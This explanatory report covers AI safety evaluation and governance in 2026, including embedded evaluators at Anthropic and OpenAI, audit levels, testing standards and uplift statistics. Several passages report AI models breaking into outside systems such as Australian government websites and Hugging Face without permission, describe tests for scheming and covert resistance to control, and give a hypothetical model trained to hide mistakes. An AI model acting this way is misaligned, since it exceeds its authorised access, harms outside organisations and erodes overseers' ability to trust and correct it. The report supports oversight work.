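UK AISI is best known for testing whether models could help with serious attacks. Singapore's institute has paid more attention to ordinary products. It contributed a paper to the network's 2026 meeting about how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and users, rather than the model alone, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

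Singapore and South Korea also followed up the third exercise with their own study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It covers 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts, in which an agent might send private information to the wrong people even without an attacker. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its personnel files might learn more from this study than from a simulated cyberattack.

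South Korea's institute ran its own experiment during the third exercise, testing whether making a model's answers more random changed how safely an agent behaved. It found no significant effect. Larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, with one exception that the Korean team could not explain. Japan's institute helped to lead the multilingual exercise, and in the third exercise it reviewed the Japanese results and checked Singapore's work in English.

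These exercises place no duty on a developer. The EU AI Office is unusual among the network's members because it also enforces a law on AI models. Australia may be moving in the same direction. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended independent safety audits of leading AI companies, in which experts would have access to the companies' systems, as UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reported. The committee also wanted any company that trains a frontier model in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to new models. That would give the government leverage, but only over companies that want to train models there.

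The committee made its recommendations after learning that OpenAI's experimental models had entered Australian government websites without permission during training. OpenAI took months to identify the problem and tell the government. The government had already planned to introduce a law covering frontier models by the end of 2026, with passage expected in early 2027.

### Britain's missing AI bill

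Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on it soon, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to give the institute a basis in law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have made it somewhat more independent of ministers.

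The government had introduced no such bill by December 2025. An article on the Labour website LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), blamed "competing priorities". In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

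On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, recommended a broad AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its main complaint was that British law mostly applies once somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls more on the user than the designer. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

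In November the House of Commons committee on business and trade proposed that ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or prohibit a model's release.

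Keeping the regulator separate partly answers the argument about trust, because companies could still talk to scientists who have no power to punish them. But the proposal also relies on the institute's evidence, so a company would know that a weakness it revealed to the institute might soon reach the regulator. Parliament could forbid the institute to pass on what companies tell it voluntarily, much as the American bill on CAISI proposes, but the regulator would then need its own testers and its own right of access. The committee's plan would at least provide legal access if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

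### The Manchester Compact

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, sought an international agreement instead. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter in which UK AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

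Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

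Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is reasonable because most leading Western developers are American, and one that disliked a British law could release its products later in Britain than elsewhere. However, Google DeepMind is based in London, so a national law would reach at least one leading developer directly. The Commons business committee also warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

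The international route is also slow. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Meanwhile, Burnham has offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

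The compact would also need support from Washington to cover most of the leading developers. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On the day of Burnham's warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. Britain has no power to order or extend such a delay.

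## How independent are private evaluators?

Private evaluators have no more legal power over AI companies than Britain's institute does, and no government supports them when a company refuses them access. But in autumn 2026, two companies began to let some evaluators work in company offices. Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR nearly the same access as its own risk teams have. OpenAI agreed to host assessors from four organisations, on stricter terms.

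### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could catch one that misbehaved. It tests models before release and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. It also attacks companies' monitoring systems to find gaps. METR's work log lists two three-week exercises of this kind in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities.

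Donations fund almost all of METR's work. The donors include charitable foundations, UK AISI and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, roughly seven times what CAISI receives in a year. METR's Elizabeth Barnes has explained that it needs a lot of money partly because it competes with AI companies for staff.

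Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Its *Scheming research* lists strategic deception and sabotage among the behaviours Apollo tested for in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also has a commercial interest, because it sells a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies deception and manipulation by models and builds tools for analysing what AI agents have done.

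Other evaluators have narrower specialities. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

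### How a company can influence an evaluator it does not pay

Evaluators who refuse a company's money avoid one source of pressure, but the company may still choose who does the evaluation, what they see, how long they have and what they publish. It can also decline to invite them back.

METR disclosed in one evaluation report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reported. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people involved in that evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thought that people with the right expertise would probably have met during their careers. The field consists of a few dozen organisations. A ban on all personal ties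 would exclude many of the people best able to spot a problem, so evaluators may have to settle for disclosing those ties and keeping the closest friends of company staff off a project.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A four-day test can find flaws, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model has none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

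Giving evaluators more time or cutting their ties to companies would not fix weak evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results get less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it was hard to tell whether current evaluations are sufficient, but he counted them among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

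METR's experience with Anthropic is evidence against the plausible fear that companies drop harsh critics. In May 2026 METR publicly found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report and published both its original review and an updated one. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But METR is unusually prominent and well funded, and dropping it would have attracted attention, so a small group with one contract might not feel as safe.

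### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. This came after disclosures that summer that models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

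A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, in place by mid-October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
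| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone could detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Code, data, training results and models relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
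| Staff interviews | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence | Transluce's own conclusions, but nothing about internal-only models |

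The largest practical difference is who decides where to look. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead from a document to the person who wrote it, unless it runs into an excluded category. At OpenAI, Apollo has to work within agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, although it can suggest employees to interview. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

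An OpenAI employee would also need courage to raise a concern with Apollo's team. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He argued that the dismissals could discourage others from talking, whether or not they were justified. He wrote that all three saw the November terms as a retreat from the promise made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

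Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its constraints as essential. The right offers protection because a report full of refused requests would embarrass OpenAI, but readers would still not learn what the employee had said.

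Transluce has a similar right to report which requests OpenAI declined. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise complaints with it. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap. The OpenAI models that entered Australian government websites were experimental and still in training, so a public report on released models alone could miss similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, which gives Transluce some reason to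 be tactful in the meantime.

METR's terms are narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was smaller than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.

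Mowshowitz welcomed all four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

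Anthropic's better terms apply to only one evaluator. Another evaluator, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, so Anthropic must approve whatever SecureBio publishes. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

Evaluators also need enough people to use the access they are given. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. They had six days on site over three visits and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. At Anthropic, METR's six people will have an entire company's training records, incident reports and test results to review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted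 in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up.

### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training methods and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see more than the public does, but many also work with Anthropic's competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic therefore withholds its models' architecture from METR, although it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. The six METR staff work separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

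Evaluators can leak secrets without meaning to. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and a nonprofit may be less able than a large AI company to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

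A company might also need time to fix a weakness before the public learns about it. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), and its November protocols provide for delays before publication. As with government tests, this is a good reason for delaying publication of an unfixed flaw, but not for delaying a finding that managers ignored a warning.

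Sometimes the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company rewards its model in an unusual way that makes it better at programming but also trains it to hide mistakes. An evaluator could hardly explain why the model hides mistakes without revealing something about how the company improved its programming. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that disputes like this were a major obstacle, and that both companies had at first sought significant control over publication.

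These reasons justify excluding some material and checking a report for secrets, but they are much weaker grounds for letting a company choose which employees an evaluator can interview. Anthropic also has valuable secrets, and it agreed to more open conversations with METR by naming the few subjects that were off limits. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions.

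A company can also control publication without distorting a report much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study in February and March 2026, and approved what it could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, rather than the companies.

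### What would count as an audit?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, counts a third party's check of a developer's claims and practices as an audit only if the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing a finished model through its public interface would not meet this definition.

Their audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. A finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

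The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. As the level and scope increase, the auditor needs more access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff.

| Level | Feasibility | What the auditor works from | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Largely information that the company provides | How a particular system performed, if the company's information is right |
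| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks overall, with some trust still required |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Evidence on all relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important |

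Brundage and colleagues wrote before either company had embedded evaluators, so placing the new arrangements on this scale requires interpretation. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Its staff can examine the company's practices and check what managers say against internal records and conversations with other employees. The work would fall short of a full AAL-2 audit because METR specialises in risks from AI agents and may be able to say little about biological weapons or harm to users' mental health.

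Apollo's work at OpenAI looks like a strong AAL-1. Apollo will see training data and unreleased models, which is more access than most evaluators get, but OpenAI selects much of the evidence and all of the interviewees. Transluce's pilot also fits AAL-1 because it examines one set of tests on a few models. METR's project at OpenAI may examine a single training run in more depth than either of these, but reveal little about the rest of the company.

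If Apollo finds no sign that models resisted control, that finding would apply only to the models and periods it examined, and only if OpenAI withheld nothing important. If METR reports no problems at Anthropic, that would support a broader claim about how the company handles risks from its agents. Neither report could rule out a determined effort by a company to mislead its evaluators.

The paper also recommends ways to protect auditors from influence. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work and influence if companies and governments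 adopted the recommendations, though the authors also want an outside body that could revoke auditors' accreditation.

### Accountants, rating agencies and bank examiners

Accenture is both a paid evaluator for Anthropic and a promoter of its tools, which raises an old problem from accounting. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from advising the company as from checking its accounts. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

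Financial auditors have advantages that AI evaluators lack. American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor has to hire another. Auditors also have detailed rules that define accurate accounts. An AI evaluator that loses access to one leading developer loses a large share of the companies it could examine, and nothing obliges the developer to replace it. METR, however, takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, so unlike an accounting firm, it loses no income when one of them is unhappy.

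Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Banks paid for these ratings and could take their business elsewhere, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. But the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, so an agency that charged nothing would have made some of the same mistakes with the same models. Reuel's criticism of AI evaluation suggests a similar danger, in which honest evaluators reassure the public using tests that do not measure the risk.

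Anthropic prefers to compare METR's staff with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Both groups learn from being on the premises every day. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order changes. METR can publish a critical report, which might alarm Anthropic's customers and investors but would not force the company to do anything. Some critics of private auditors want governments to regulate AI companies directly instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

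### A clearinghouse to choose and pay evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a way to keep private evaluators but stop companies from choosing them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies could opt in by paying a fee. The clearinghouse would use the fees to fund auditors and would assign them to companies.

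An auditor would then have less reason to please a developer, because a harsh report would not lose it the next assignment. New firms could also enter the field without first persuading an AI company to let them in. Anthropic has accepted part of the argument. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company announced it would pay Accenture, it also said pooled or government funding would be better.

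One proposal is for Congress to let federal agencies oversee private auditors instead of testing models directly, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made the agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. The proposed clearinghouse would face political pressure too. The White House pushed out one director of CAISI and halted most of its public assessments, and it could try to influence who audits a favoured company. Spreading the work among many private auditors would make it harder to control every finding, as long as officials could not easily revoke an auditor's accreditation.

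A clearinghouse would also require money and time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, or at least $400 million a year between them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A shared fund could start much smaller, but METR's $71 million suggests that even nonprofits need substantial sums for this work. Auditors would also need secure offices and time to learn each company's systems. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it moved in, and a newly assigned team would lack that experience.

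Neutral assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors. Few organisations can test for scheming, and if only two or three are qualified, a company can guess which ones might audit it and try to win favour with all of them. The voluntary fee is a bigger weakness, because a developer that expected a bad audit could stop paying. That would end its own audits and leave less money for everyone else's.

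## Who has tried to set common standards for testing?

A clearinghouse like the one Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would need minimum standards for its auditors, and several bodies have started writing such standards. NIST has produced most of the guidance on running tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on how companies manage AI and how certifiers check those companies. A group of private evaluators has written a standard for its own work.

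None of these documents sets a pass mark for a model, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that can take over a company's network. Certificates are also rare.

| Document | Written by | Subject | Status | Can anyone get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Managing the risk of misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 | No |
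| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI | Tests that a computer runs and grades | Initial public draft, January 2026 | No |
| NIST AI 800-3 | NIST | Statistics for test results | Published February 2026 | No |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | CAISI | Uplift studies | Initial public draft, November 2026 | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | How an organisation handles AI risks | Published January 2023 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Joint ISO and IEC committee | How an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 | Yes, the organisation |
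| ISO/IEC 42006 | Joint ISO and IEC committee | Firms that certify others against 42001 | Published July 2025 | Certifiers can get accreditation |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Conditions for outside evaluations | Adopted by several evaluators | No |

### Guidance on running a test

The US AI Safety Institute wrote AI 800-1 for developers worried about deliberate misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a second public draft, open for comment until 15 March 2025. The draft's title used "dual-use foundation models", the term from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before comments closed.

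Under AI 800-1, a developer would start before training, by predicting what a new model might let a criminal do. It would then decide how much risk it could accept, protect the model's weights from theft, measure the risk and release the model only once the risk was under control. Because each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk, two companies could get the same result on the same test and both follow the guidance, even if only one released its model.

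AI 800-2 is closer to a manual for testers and covers automated benchmarks. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's three parts: choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft advises testers to begin by writing down what ability they want to measure and how somebody will use the results.

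A government department might want a model that can check long benefit claims for missing information. Under the draft, its staff would first record that they are choosing between suppliers and need a model that reads long documents carefully. They would then find it hard to justify picking a model because it scored best on a general science quiz. This precaution is basic, but organisations short of time often use whatever benchmark is at hand.

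CAISI also said that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, stable over time and easy to check. They are less useful when the answer is a matter of judgement, when conditions keep changing or when a person works alongside the model. At least the last of these applies when a model helps a novice in a laboratory, which is one reason uplift studies need guidance of their own.

NIST followed with AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes the central distinction in AI 800-3, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy across all similar questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is 80%, with no margin of error. But if the questions are a random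 sample of the ones a tester could have asked, 80% is only an estimate of the model's accuracy on all such questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%.

Someone comparing two models on one benchmark may need only the first figure. A regulator is more likely to need the second, since criminals will not ask the same questions as the benchmark. Many evaluators publish scores without making clear which of the two they are reporting. NIST highlights a family of statistical models for estimating both, closely related to the item response theory that CAISI uses to rank Chinese and American AI models. These statistical models can give more precise margins of error than simple averages if the analyst specifies them correctly.

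### Hidden questions and home-made tests

NIST also runs tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, uses questions that developers have not seen. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, an organisation with expert data can submit a data set and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same measures. Anyone who accepts the programme's rules can apply.

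The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and involve models that handle both images and text. The programme therefore does not test for dangerous capabilities, although the same arrangement could work for such tests. Participating developers receive scores and comparisons, but there is no certificate or pass mark.

In August NIST released a draft, open for comment until 6 October, that takes almost the opposite approach. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". NIST calls the result a TEVV-Athlon, after "testing, evaluation, validation and verification". A hospital and a bank could follow the same method and produce tests with nothing in common. That makes sense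 when each is checking that a product suits it, but it would not help a regulator compare two developers.

NIST's publications are guidance, not formal standards, but the agency has a process for turning guidance into standards. It writes a "zero draft", collects comments and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. One of the first two zero drafts covers testing, and the other covers how developers document their models and data. NIST expects the texts to change once a standards body takes them up, because other countries and companies will then have a say.

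### How many people does an uplift study need?

The following example is invented. A tester randomly divides 100 novices into two groups of 50 and sets them all the same laboratory task. With a model's help, 20 of 50 succeed, or 40%. Without it, 12 of 50 succeed, or 24%. The uplift is 16 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.092

or about 9.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2 to +34 points. On this evidence the model might have slightly hindered people, or it might have more than doubled their chance of success.

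Whether the developer should have to add safeguards depends on a rule that the numbers cannot supply. Here are three that a sensible person might propose:

- **Act if the whole interval is above zero.** It starts at −2, so the developer can go ahead.
- **Act if the best estimate is above 10 points.** It is 16, so the developer must add safeguards.
- **Act unless the study rules out an uplift of 20 points.** The interval reaches 34, so the developer must add safeguards.

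The first rule requires proof of danger before anyone acts, while the last requires something closer to proof of safety. Even the first rule can give different results for the same 100 people, depending on what the tester assumes. If the tester considers only whether the model helps, and ignores the possibility that it hinders, the standard calculation puts the lower limit just under +1 point instead of −2, which triggers the rule.

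The number of participants matters as much. If the tester doubled both groups and got the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about +3 to +29 points, and the model would trigger the first rule despite being no more dangerous. That rule gives a developer a reason to run a small study, because a vague result counts in its favour, while the last rule encourages a large study, because a small one cannot rule out much.

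With 50 people in each group, the first rule would usually miss a real effect of this size. If the true success rates were 40% and 24%, the whole interval would lie above zero in only about 40% of studies. Raising that to 80%, a common target in medical trials, would take about 130 people in each group. That is expensive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants altogether, and this invented study would need 260. (The figure depends on the success rates, so a task that almost nobody completes would need a different number.)

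Testers also have to fix the number of participants in advance. If a model gives no uplift, but a tester analyses the results after each fifth of the participants and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A developer could do the reverse and stop recruiting while the confidence interval still includes zero. A useful baseline would therefore require testers to record the sample size, the smallest uplift that matters and the decision rule before the first participant starts. They would also need to define success and specify what the comparison group can use, since people with an older AI model may do better than people with only a search engine.

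Testers have not yet agreed on common standards. NIST opened the initial draft of SP 2400-801 for comment on 24 November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments close on 22 February 2027, and any advice on sample size or decision rules is provisional until then.

### Certifying the company

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deals with organisations more than models. Congress ordered it, and NIST published it in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that makes or uses AI. It groups the work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out where they arise), measure (assess them) and manage (decide what to do about them). Each organisation chooses its own measures and tolerance for risk. Politics also affects the framework to some extent, since Trump's AI Action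 Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics but sets requirements that an auditor can check. A company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. An outside certifier examines the records and interviews staff. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check every year.

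Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its models still gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The audit establishes that a company has a working process for managing AI and improving after mistakes, not that a particular test environment has no connection to the internet, so the certifier need not have been careless. A business customer can reasonably treat the certificate as a sign of an organised supplier, but it provides very little evidence about whether a frontier model is dangerous.

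The value of a certificate also depends on the competence of the firm that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for those firms, including how much their auditors must know about AI and how they work out the time an audit needs. It adds to an older, general standard for firms that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, which resembles the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI. But the standard applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, so METR could not use it to show that it is good at testing whether an AI agent might evade its monitors.

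ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, would be a closer match for organisations that test models. Laboratories that check drinking water or building materials use it to show their competence. It requires a laboratory to use methods that suit their purpose and to estimate the uncertainty of its results, which is easier for lead in water than for a model's tendency to deceive. Accreditation would be more credible for simple automated benchmarks than for the tests that security agencies want most.

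The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, wrote AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and openness of an outside evaluation. Evaluators adopt it themselves, and no accredited body certifies that they have complied. An evaluator negotiating with a large developer can still point to it as a shared minimum instead of asking for a favour. Readers could also use it to judge SecureBio's shortened test of Astra, although it could not have made OpenAI wait.

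### Guidance for tests that go wrong

Attacks that AI agents carried out during tests in 2026 led NIST, NSA and CISA to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October. It is the only one of these documents that covers incident response in detail, and it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

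The agencies had to define a new kind of incident, which they call an "SI control incident". The National Law Review explained that the AI system is the source of the trouble in these incidents, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. These can include unauthorised payments and messages. If a hacker tricks an agent into doing something harmful, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

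The definition is hard to apply to the tests that the outside firm Irregular had left connected to the internet, because the models had instructions to hack something. A company might argue that its agent was following instructions, but that argument looks weak, because nobody had told the models to attack outside organisations and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. Another category, for near misses, would cover an agent that found the open connection but did not use it.

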